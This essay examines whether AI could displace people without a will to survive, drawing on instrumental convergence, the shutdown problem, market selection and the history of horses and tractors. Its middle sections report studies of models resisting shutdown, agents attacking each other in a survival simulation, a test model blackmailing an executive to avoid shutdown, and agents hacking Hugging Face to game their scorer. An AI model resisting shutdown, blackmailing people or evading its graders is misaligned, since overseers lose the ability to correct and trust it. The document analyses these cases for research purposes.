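Boudry argues that the word "goal" hides this difference. An animal's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the situation. He doesn't think goals have to be conscious. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but the genes for the markings become more common if the birds are fooled. A language model that produces a false statement has no such stake in the result.

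### Displacement without a motive

These arguments make it unlikely that a tool has anything like an animal's will to live. They leave open whether displacement requires one.

Darwin did not think that the struggle for existence required a motive. In *On the Origin of Species* he wrote that he used the phrase "in a large and metaphorical sense", including one living thing's dependence on another and success in leaving offspring. Two dogs that fight over food in a famine are struggling in the ordinary sense. A plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought only in that it depends on moisture. Mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants because birds spread the seeds of whichever berries they eat, which requires no desire on the mistletoe's part.

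Most of the cases of displacement in nature described earlier also involved no motive. *Paramecium aurelia*, squirrelpox and the chytrid fungus have no nervous systems. Foxes do have drives, but they kill wallabies for food and do not aim to wipe them out. The equations for competition have no term for what either species wants.

Boudry would accept most of this. He writes that a virus may not "want" to kill anyone but can still do great damage. For him, the important difference is that a virus's genes spread or die out according to what the virus does. This argument is about reproduction and doesn't depend on motives.

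People use "survival drive" for at least three things that need not occur together. One is a felt drive, such as the fear of death. Another is self-preserving behaviour, which is anything a system does that keeps it running, whether or not it feels anything. A third is independent reproduction, in which a population makes its own successors without anyone deciding that it should.

| | Felt drive | Self-preserving behaviour | Independent reproduction |
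|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Mule | Probably | Yes | No, because mules are almost always sterile |
| Dandelion | No | Yes, it grows towards light and regrows from its root | Yes |
| Virus | No | Very little | Yes, inside the cells of a host |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | No | Yes, it returns to its charger and avoids stairs | No |
| Car | No | Hardly any | No |

A felt drive to survive matters little to displacement. A mule tries to stay alive, but the number of mules depends on how many mules people choose to breed. A virus can sweep through a population that has never been exposed to it, even though it has no wish to survive.

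Self-preserving behaviour matters because a system that avoids shutdown weakens people's control over it, even if it feels nothing and cannot reproduce. The case for treating AI systems as domesticated depends on that control, since it assumes that people can withdraw a system that turns out badly.

### Staying switched on to fetch the coffee

Self-preserving behaviour could also arise without evolution. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expected such systems, among other things, to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

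According to this argument, which became known as instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals will seek many of the same things, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that has to bring someone a coffee. As he put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," so the robot has a reason to stay in operation even if it doesn't value its own existence.

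Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if it keeps running, and a 20 per cent chance of being switched off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. If it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the delivery, its chance is 90 per cent. A robot that ranks plans only by the chance of delivering coffee will therefore disable the switch, although it has no fear of death and nobody bred it to survive.

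The designers could try giving the robot credit for shutting down. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 point and a shutdown is worth half a point. Leaving the switch alone earns an average of 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 points, but disabling it still earns 0.9. If a shutdown is worth a full point, leaving the switch alone earns 0.92, but the robot can earn 1 by pressing the switch itself and never fetching the coffee. The robot has no reason to either disable or press the switch only if a shutdown is worth exactly 0.9 points.

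The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this result in 2024. Thornley made six assumptions about how an agent's preferences fit together (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Under those assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent its shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

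One of the assumptions is that the agent's preferences depend only on outcomes, not on whether it has tampered with the switch. In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way, which would break this assumption. If the coffee robot gets no credit for a shutdown, then under this rule it earns nothing by disabling the switch or pressing it, and 0.72 by leaving it alone, so it leaves the switch alone.

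The rule solves the problem for a robot that calculates in this way. It is harder to apply to current AI models, because developers reward good behaviour in training and cannot be sure that the model will behave the same way elsewhere. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection. In a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this now wasted time. Similarly, a model that has learned not to resist shutdown in tests might still resist it in an unfamiliar setting.

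### Whether AI systems have the right kind of goals

The coffee robot has one goal and does whatever serves it best. Critics of instrumental convergence doubt that real AI systems are like this.

Drexler points out that the argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake. A model can reason about how a company might increase its profits without trying to increase them. He thinks many writers forget this condition and assume that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself.

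Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, and avoiding shutdown may help with one while harming another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk has to cover cases in which the agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that resists shutdown in ordinary cases might accept it in those.

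Boudry again points to chess programs, none of which resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. But that may be mostly because no chess move can affect the power supply, not because the programs' goal is modest. An agent that can read email and run commands on a computer may learn that someone plans to shut it down, and it may have ways to interfere.

Bales and colleagues also note that instrumental convergence assumes AI systems will have goals, but they report two reasons the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives for expecting this. Systems that pursue goals competently are useful for complex tasks, so developers may build them on purpose. Training a model to do such tasks may also produce unintended goals.

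*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses animals to explain how unintended goals could arise. Squirrels hoard nuts because they have an urge to, without any plan for leaving descendants. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water and ignore a visible leak if it is silent. Natural selection favoured simple urges that usually worked. According to the supplement, AI training similarly reinforces whatever produces better scores soonest, and this has already given some chatbots a tendency to flatter their users.

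Companies did not set out to create flattery in their models, but users often reward it with their approval. It is less obvious why training would reward self-preservation. A model in training may earn no reward if an obstacle stops it before it finishes a long task. Training might then favour getting past interruptions, and the model could treat a request to shut down as another interruption.

Drexler does not rule this out. He distinguishes foundational drives, which would come with intelligence itself, from "contingent agency", which comes from choices such as rewarding a system for results or training it on records of human behaviour. He expects that developers can avoid or correct the contingent kind. For large projects, he suggests that some models draw up plans, people choose among the plans, and other models carry out limited tasks.

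His argument is persuasive against the view that intelligence inevitably brings a survival drive. It is less reassuring about systems that companies have already trained to work alone for long periods, since these may have acquired self-preserving behaviour in the ways he describes.

### Agents that were told they could die

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos that recent years had shown AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) questions such claims and suggests that people fear machines with desires more than machines with knowledge.

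Masumori and Ikegami (2025) ran the experiment that bears most directly on Harari's claim, a simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*. They placed agents run by eight language models on a 30-by-30 grid and did not tell them to survive. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and could find more energy on the grid. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

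In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no more to find. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents did so in half of theirs. Agents using the other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared their energy in 83 per cent of trials.

Another test put survival in conflict with a task. The researchers told agents to fetch treasure, and in one version the only route crossed poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both versions.

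Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have absorbed survival strategies from human writing. This is plausible, and it would mean that machines could acquire self-preserving behaviour without evolving. But the instructions also pointed the agents towards survival. They stated that an agent without energy would "die", listed killing as an option, reported how many steps each agent had survived, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". An agent may also have avoided the poison simply because it judged that it would die before reaching the treasure and so fail the task anyway.

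The results also do not look like the effects of a stable drive. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents killed in half the trials, apparently to stay alive, yet always walked into poison when told to. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. The researchers took this as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, since death in a game is not real. The drop fits at least as well with a model that adapts its behaviour to whatever scenario the prompt describes.

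The samples also appear to be small. All the attack and compliance rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8 times in 100.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Thorstad examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that tested whether models would allow a shutdown in the middle of a task. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

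Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they also said that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent.

Thorstad thinks the original result is unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also objects that the study covers a single harmless task. Both points fairly limit what the study shows about catastrophes, but it still shows that some models will work around a shutdown to finish something trivial, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

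In a follow-up study, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when they were told how to comply with it. The models also stopped resisting when they were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. An agent that wanted to survive should have resisted more strongly after learning this. The models behaved as if they had been unsure which instruction to follow.

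The most widely reported case seems to support the opposite view. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, its model Claude managed email for a fictional company. It found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, interprets such behaviour as role-play. Boudry quotes him in Human Progress as saying that a model will write like a rogue AI in a scenario about one, just as it would write romantically in a romance novel. Boudry adds that the scenario contained heavy hints. The emails presented the shutdown as something like a death, and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the model as if they were losing a friend.

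Role-play explains better than a fixed desire to survive why small changes in wording have such large effects, both here and in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation. But almost anything a model does resembles something in its training data, so Krier's reading is hard to test unless researchers remove the dramatic cues and check whether the behaviour stops.

It also has little bearing on safety. A blackmail threat can do the same harm whether or not the sender is playing a role, and a real company's inbox could contain similar cues by accident. Boudry accepts this and advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

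### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could break into software. The incident is useful evidence because nobody had given the models a scenario in which they would be shut down.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a study of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Around 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

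OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents looked for ways to cheat and quickly worked out how to produce the answers they needed. But they mistakenly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how this scorer worked.

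Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a shorter summary with the same title, that this was also the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Others hoped to find solutions to their own tasks, or to get credentials and computing infrastructure the group could share.

The transcripts suggest that the incident was not "functional self-preservation", although a reader commenting on Boudry's essay had described it that way. The agents worked for days to produce an answer that would pass, even though submitting an answer ended an agent's run. Some took part in experiments that risked their own chance of success, and several crashed or ended their own runs to give the others information. One agent reasoned that it would gain nothing from such an experiment but that its peers would. Another gave up a similar plan because it might have spoiled its own score.

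The agents that made these sacrifices often gave up little. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers that had little of their computing budget left and would soon have stopped anyway. Most of the agents were also copies of one model, so an agent could end its run without any loss to the model. Their behaviour is therefore stronger evidence against a desire to keep a particular run going than against a desire to preserve the model, although the investigators do not report that second desire either.

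The evidence has other limits. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. A model's written reasoning may also not show why it acts as it does.

Even so, the incident weakens the idea that an AI system without drives of its own will wait for instructions. Some of these agents worked for days on one set of instructions and sought access, credentials and allies that their tasks did not call for. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would seek resources to achieve their goals, and these agents did something similar in pursuit of a test score.

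The pursuit also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct much of the group's research. This persistence makes it less reassuring that AI systems often lack a continuous self. But OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and sharing notes made one agent another's successor only in the way that one worker succeeds another.

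## How market competition selects traits nobody chose

A population of machines can change even if none of them tries to survive, because customers and companies decide which ones to keep, mostly by price and performance. Traits that no customer asked for and no designer intended can spread along with the traits people pay for.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian explained how a market can select without a plan. Textbooks at the time usually assumed that firms work out how to make the largest possible profit. Alchian replied that firms rarely know enough to do this, and that economists don't need to assume they do. Firms that earn more than they spend stay in business and firms that keep making losses close, whatever their owners intended.

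Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road would still be moving. An economist who knew which road had petrol could predict the traffic without knowing anything about the drivers, and could easily mistake the lucky drivers for good planners.

Imitation passes on the traits of successful firms. Firms copy what profitable rivals have in common, often without knowing which features made them profitable, so they may copy useless or harmful features too. Alchian added that a firm sometimes innovates by accident, when it copies a rival badly and the mistake proves profitable.

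### Between breeding and blind selection

Alchian thought that real firms, unlike the drivers, do not act at random. If they did, the market would be blind selection. He held that foresight is enough to make a firm succeed, but that a firm can also succeed without it. Most markets therefore resemble Darwin's unconscious selection. A phone buyer, for example, may choose carefully, but she isn't choosing what phones will be like in twenty years.

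Either of the sheep owners in Darwin's example could have changed course if he had disliked what was happening to his flock, but a manager who foresees a bad result may be unable to prevent it. If her company gives up a profitable but harmful feature, rivals that keep it may take her customers, and people can still buy the harmful product from those rivals.

How much choice a developer has depends on her company's profit margin. In Alchian's account, a company survives if it makes a profit, even if it could make a larger one. A company that keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit can therefore spend another 5 per cent of revenue on safety and stay in business, but one that keeps 2 per cent can do so only if its customers will pay more or its rivals have to do the same. Hendrycks's argument that competition leaves developers little choice is therefore more plausible for companies struggling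 to break even than for very profitable ones.

Selection by profit can also benefit everyone. The economist Donald Boudreaux, writing as DBx in *Quotation of the Day* (2019), reads Alchian's "success" as an arrangement that leaves all parties better off and helps outsiders. Many profitable arrangements do this, since customers can usually refuse to buy. But a firm can also profit at outsiders' expense and survive just as well.

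### A market of language models

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a market could change AI agents in ways nobody had paid for. Each simulated market had 20 agents, which all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

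Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers' program randomly picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the same model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

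The agents had no information about the payments or the bankruptcies, received no feedback and kept no memory from one round to the next, so they could not plan to do well. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about which market they were for.

Most of the first agents were heading for bankruptcy in both markets. In the market with fines, an agent has to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37 per cent of the time, so they lost an average of 215 units a round and were likely to last about five rounds. In the market with a charge per token, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens, and the first agents wrote about 309.

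The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Each market changed the trait it put a price on. The charge per token also reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, although no market rewarded inaccuracy. This was a correlated response, like the pecking among hens bred for eggs. Language models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps, so prompts that saved tokens also produced more errors. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.82.

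The cause is easy to see in the surviving prompts. Prompts from the market with fines included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market that charged for tokens, one prompt included "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs with the token charge, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

#### The control without selection

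Rewriting a prompt repeatedly might change it in a consistent direction even if no prompt has an advantage. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third condition without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. Answers also became longer, and the researchers could not rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate. Such a tendency would belong to the second term of Price's equation, the change between a design and its successors.

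The rise in accuracy under fines is less impressive when compared with the control. The final figure of 94 per cent is 27 points above the control, so rewriting alone may have produced up to half of the 57-point rise. It probably produced less, because on average less than one agent went bankrupt per round in this market, so the program rewrote fewer prompts. Under the token charge, accuracy finished 57 points below the control, which makes the charge's effect look stronger, since selection appears to have overcome a tendency for rewriting to raise accuracy.

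#### How far the result extends

Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of problem, wrote the market rules themselves and adjusted some settings after a pilot. They chose arithmetic because they already knew that models solve it better with more tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a market can change a trait that has no price, but not how often markets will do so in ways nobody could have predicted.

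The simulated customers were also unusually careless, paying agents 100 units for every answer even when nine in ten were wrong. Real customers who checked the answers would stop paying, so the result applies best to services whose buyers cannot or do not check the work. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poorly performing agents are less likely to succeed where people verify the work. They did not test a market that, like many real ones, priced both accuracy and tokens.

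Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent agents to the selfish systems Hendrycks described, since these agents stayed in business by giving useless answers, though none was pursuing its own interest. Among recent warnings about the uncontrolled evolution of AI, they also cite a 2026 paper by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The experiment is at least consistent with that title, because anyone who relied on the silent agents' sums could come to harm even though the agents had no aims of their own.

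Selection can also favour cooperation. In an experiment discussed by Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game of giving resources to one another and kept the top half of each generation. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control without selection, so the way agents wrote new strategies may explain part of the difference. But if the same selection rule can have opposite effects on two models, we cannot predict the result from the rule alone.

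### Models trained to win an audience

Customers can reward a harmful trait even when they choose carefully. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of simulated audiences that compared messages before picking one. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

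For each product, a model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They repeated both methods with simulated voters and social media users. Another model then checked new messages for falsehoods and other problems, and El and Zou had people test its accuracy.

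The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean audiences had no preference between the trained and untrained versions.

| Task and model | Win rate of the trained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
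| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description had not mentioned the material. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts increased in both models.

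Real people, like the simulated customers, favoured the trained Llama model's product descriptions, preferring them in 520 of the 925 paired comparisons El and Zou showed them, or 56 per cent. But the study did not establish that people preferred those descriptions because they were false.

Most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Llama's false sales pitches rose from about 23 to 26 in a thousand. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look worse by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

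It is also unclear how much of the dishonesty spread because it won customers. With the simpler training method, Qwen's false sales pitches increased by more than half, yet its win rate hardly changed, so training may have made the model less careful in general. El and Zou mainly compared the trained models with untrained ones. They could have used a model trained on randomly picked messages as a control, like the one in Pilgrim's experiment. Llama's social media posts became more accurate under both methods, so competing for an audience does not always favour falsehood.

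Customers can also reward a trait that harms them directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and leaves them with no desire to dominate anyone. But submissive systems also tend to flatter. On this account, flattery could confirm some users' unrealistic beliefs and make those users more extreme. If this is right, market competition could produce AI that harms its users without ever resisting them.

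### Why flying became safer

The history of other dangerous technologies gives reasons for optimism. Boudry and Friederich point out that air travel has become much safer, even though manufacturers and airlines compete hard. They credit better engineering, national and international regulation, and passengers' demand for safety. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

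Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power. It became one of the safest energy sources, measured by expected deaths per unit of energy and counting accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. Some analysts now think nuclear regulations are too strict and have slowed the replacement of fossil fuels.

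These cases show that competition does not always make products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks accepts this too. They claim only that competition can be compatible with safety when customers want safe products, regulators enforce standards and courts hold companies liable.

The two industries met these conditions in different ways. An air crash is sudden and public, it kills the airline's own customers and crew, and investigators can usually find the cause. Nuclear power's safety record is better evidence for regulation than for customer choice, because people who buy electricity can rarely tell which plant it came from, and many nuclear plants belonged to state companies or regulated monopolies.

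Even in aviation, the feedback can come late. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a more efficient Airbus. It added software that could push the plane's nose down but left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the plane, and Boeing lost orders and billions of dollars. But airlines had bought hundreds of the planes before anyone outside Boeing understood the danger.

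### When harm is delayed, hidden or borne by others

An invented case shows how this feedback can fail. A manufacturer can save £10 million by skipping a safety test, and skipping it will cause £50 million of harm. Whether the saving pays depends on how much of the harm the company has to pay for, and when:

- **It pays for everything at once.** The company loses £40 million overall, so it has good reason to run the test.
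- **Most of the harm stays hidden.** If courts can trace only a quarter of the harm to the company, it pays £12.5 million. Skipping the test still costs more than it saves.
- **The harm appears 20 years later.** If money earns 8 per cent a year, the company can cover the full £50 million by setting aside £10.7 million now. It still loses slightly.
- **The harm is both hidden and delayed.** The company needs to set aside only £2.7 million, so skipping the test leaves it £7.3 million better off.

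Competition makes the problem worse, because a careful rival has to recover the £10 million from its customers. Liability is also a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would cause damage worth many times what a company owns, because the company cannot pay out more than it has.

Builders valued asbestos because it was cheap and did not burn, but mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, usually appears decades after exposure. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits. Like Pan Am, it paid heavily for a safety failure, but by then it had been selling asbestos for generations.

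Most of the harm from leaded petrol also fell on other people. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s because it made engines run more smoothly. Drivers got the benefit at once, while everyone nearby breathed in the lead, which damages children's brains. No driver could protect her own children by buying unleaded petrol if her neighbours kept buying leaded. Governments had to intervene, and Algeria, the last country to end sales of leaded petrol for cars, did so only in 2021.

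Boudry and Friederich mention cars as another product that competition has made safer. This is true for their occupants, who choose which car to buy. American pedestrian deaths fell to about 4,100 in 2009 but rose to about 7,500 in 2022. Larger vehicles are one suspected cause, along with faster driving and phone distraction. A car with a tall bonnet is more likely to kill a pedestrian it hits than one with a low bonnet, but pedestrians have no say in what drivers buy.

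Companies have strong reasons to correct AI failures that are visible and embarrassing. Boudry predicts in his Human Progress essay, *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, that they will rush to update a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges users to leave their spouses. Companies have less reason to correct flattery, because the users it harms may enjoy it and come back for more. False campaign messages harm voters who never used the model that wrote them, and El and Zou note that the public usually bears such harm unless a court holds the company liable. An AI system that is hard to remove may cause no trouble for years, until the firm that depends on it tries to replace it.

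Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might fail. They argue that wide use also brings many different tests and rules, much as Boudry argued about having many breeders.

The tests vary, but nearly all customers want to pay less. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems charge for tokens or limit them, much as their simulated market did. Whether anyone notices a resulting loss of quality depends on the use. An accountant may recheck an agent's sums, but an office that uses the same agent to summarise documents nobody else reads may never find the errors.

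## How a tool can displace without competing: horses and engines

Customers who want to pay less can also shrink a whole population, as happened to working horses in America. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the farm tractor, put the peak number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. By 1960 there were fewer than 3 million. Motor vehicles replaced horses sooner in the towns, and the number of horses off the farm fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to an estimated 380,000 in 1925.

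The table combines Olmstead and Rhode's figures with counts from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

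The 1954 Census of Agriculture found about 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules on farms, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news service.

The number of horses has since partly recovered. A federal survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals in January 1999, and owners kept almost all of them for recreation. About 3.2 million of them lived on farms, more than in 1960. The American Horse Council, a trade group that uses a different method, put the total at more than 6 million in 2023.

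In 1915, horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland, an area roughly the size of Montana. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture, most of which farmers turned over to dairy cows and beef cattle.

### Why the number fell

Owners controlled horse breeding almost completely. Farmers castrated most males because stallions were hard to handle, so in 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings and only 129,000 stallions. Breeders ran their work as a business and watched prices.

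Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one. When the ratio of price to cost is below 1, it is cheaper to buy a horse than to raise one. They estimated that a lasting fall of 10 per cent in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady.

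That shortfall was enough to explain the decline at the time. A herd of 19 million that falls short by 650,000 foals a year shrinks by 3.4 per cent a year, and at that rate halves in about twenty years even if every animal dies of old age. The average age of the surviving animals did rise, from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

Owners also had many horses killed, though mostly towards the end of the decline. Federally inspected slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, but about 40 per cent between 1948 and 1958, according to Csorba. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food. Slaughter sped up the decline, but breeders could have replaced those animals if anyone had wanted to buy them.

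The change took decades because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They could plough, but they could not weed between rows of growing crops until the Farmall came out in 1924, and they were poor at hauling until they had rubber tyres in the 1930s. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with tractors still kept horses or mules.

Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after allowing for inflation. Caterpillar dealers in California accepted horses in part payment for tractors and shipped the horses to the South, where cheap animals helped delay the adoption of tractors. The falling price kept existing horses at work longer, but it gave breeders even less reason to raise new ones.

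### What this kind of displacement requires

Tractors displaced horses without any drive to survive and without reproducing. Factories built them because farmers bought them.

Tractors did not displace horses by competitive exclusion, since tractors don't eat hay. Moravec expected robots to bid up the price of what humans need to live. Tractors instead helped make horse feed cheaper, because farmers needed less of it and grew more on the same land. An economist can fairly say that horses and tractors competed for farm work, but that work mattered to a horse only because the farmer fed it in return.

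A population shrinks in this way when others provide for it because it is useful, something else does its work more cheaply, and it has no other claim on the resources it needs. American horses met all three conditions around 1920. Horses kept for riding later no longer met the second, because no engine offers the pleasure of riding a horse.

Mustangs, the free-roaming horses of the American West, show why the last condition matters. Nobody fed them, so they did not depend on demand for their work. But ranchers wanted the grass they ate and pet-food companies wanted their meat, and people removed them in large numbers until Congress protected them in 1971. The law gave mustangs on public land a claim to live there whether or not they were useful to anyone.

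### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production would diminish, just as tractors had "first diminished and then eliminated" the role of horses in farming (reproduced by the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). He returned to the comparison in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983).

Leontief did not find it reassuring that workers had survived many earlier machines. In a 1982 article quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016), he argued that those machines had replaced human muscle, whereas computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in offices as well as factories.

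Leontief (1979) had also used horses to question a common measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If a farmer buys a tractor, goes from ten horses to two, and brings in the same harvest as before, the harvest per horse rises fivefold even though the tractor is replacing the horses. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that workers' jobs are safe.

The horse is also a problem for the argument from comparative advantage, which says that the weaker party always has something it can profitably sell. A horse could still do useful work in 1930 at a low enough price, but that price had fallen below what it cost to raise another horse.

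The same tractors also displaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had cut the labour needed on American farms by at least 1.7 million workers, equal to about a quarter of farm employment that year. But many of these people, or their children, took jobs in towns, and the population of the United States nearly doubled between 1910 and 1960. Farmers could also put pressure on politicians. Olmstead and Rhode think that tractors lowered crop and livestock prices and so added to the demand for government farm programmes between the wars.

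This is good evidence that people can withstand a machine that would make a working animal obsolete. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do office work, factory work and driving, because displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

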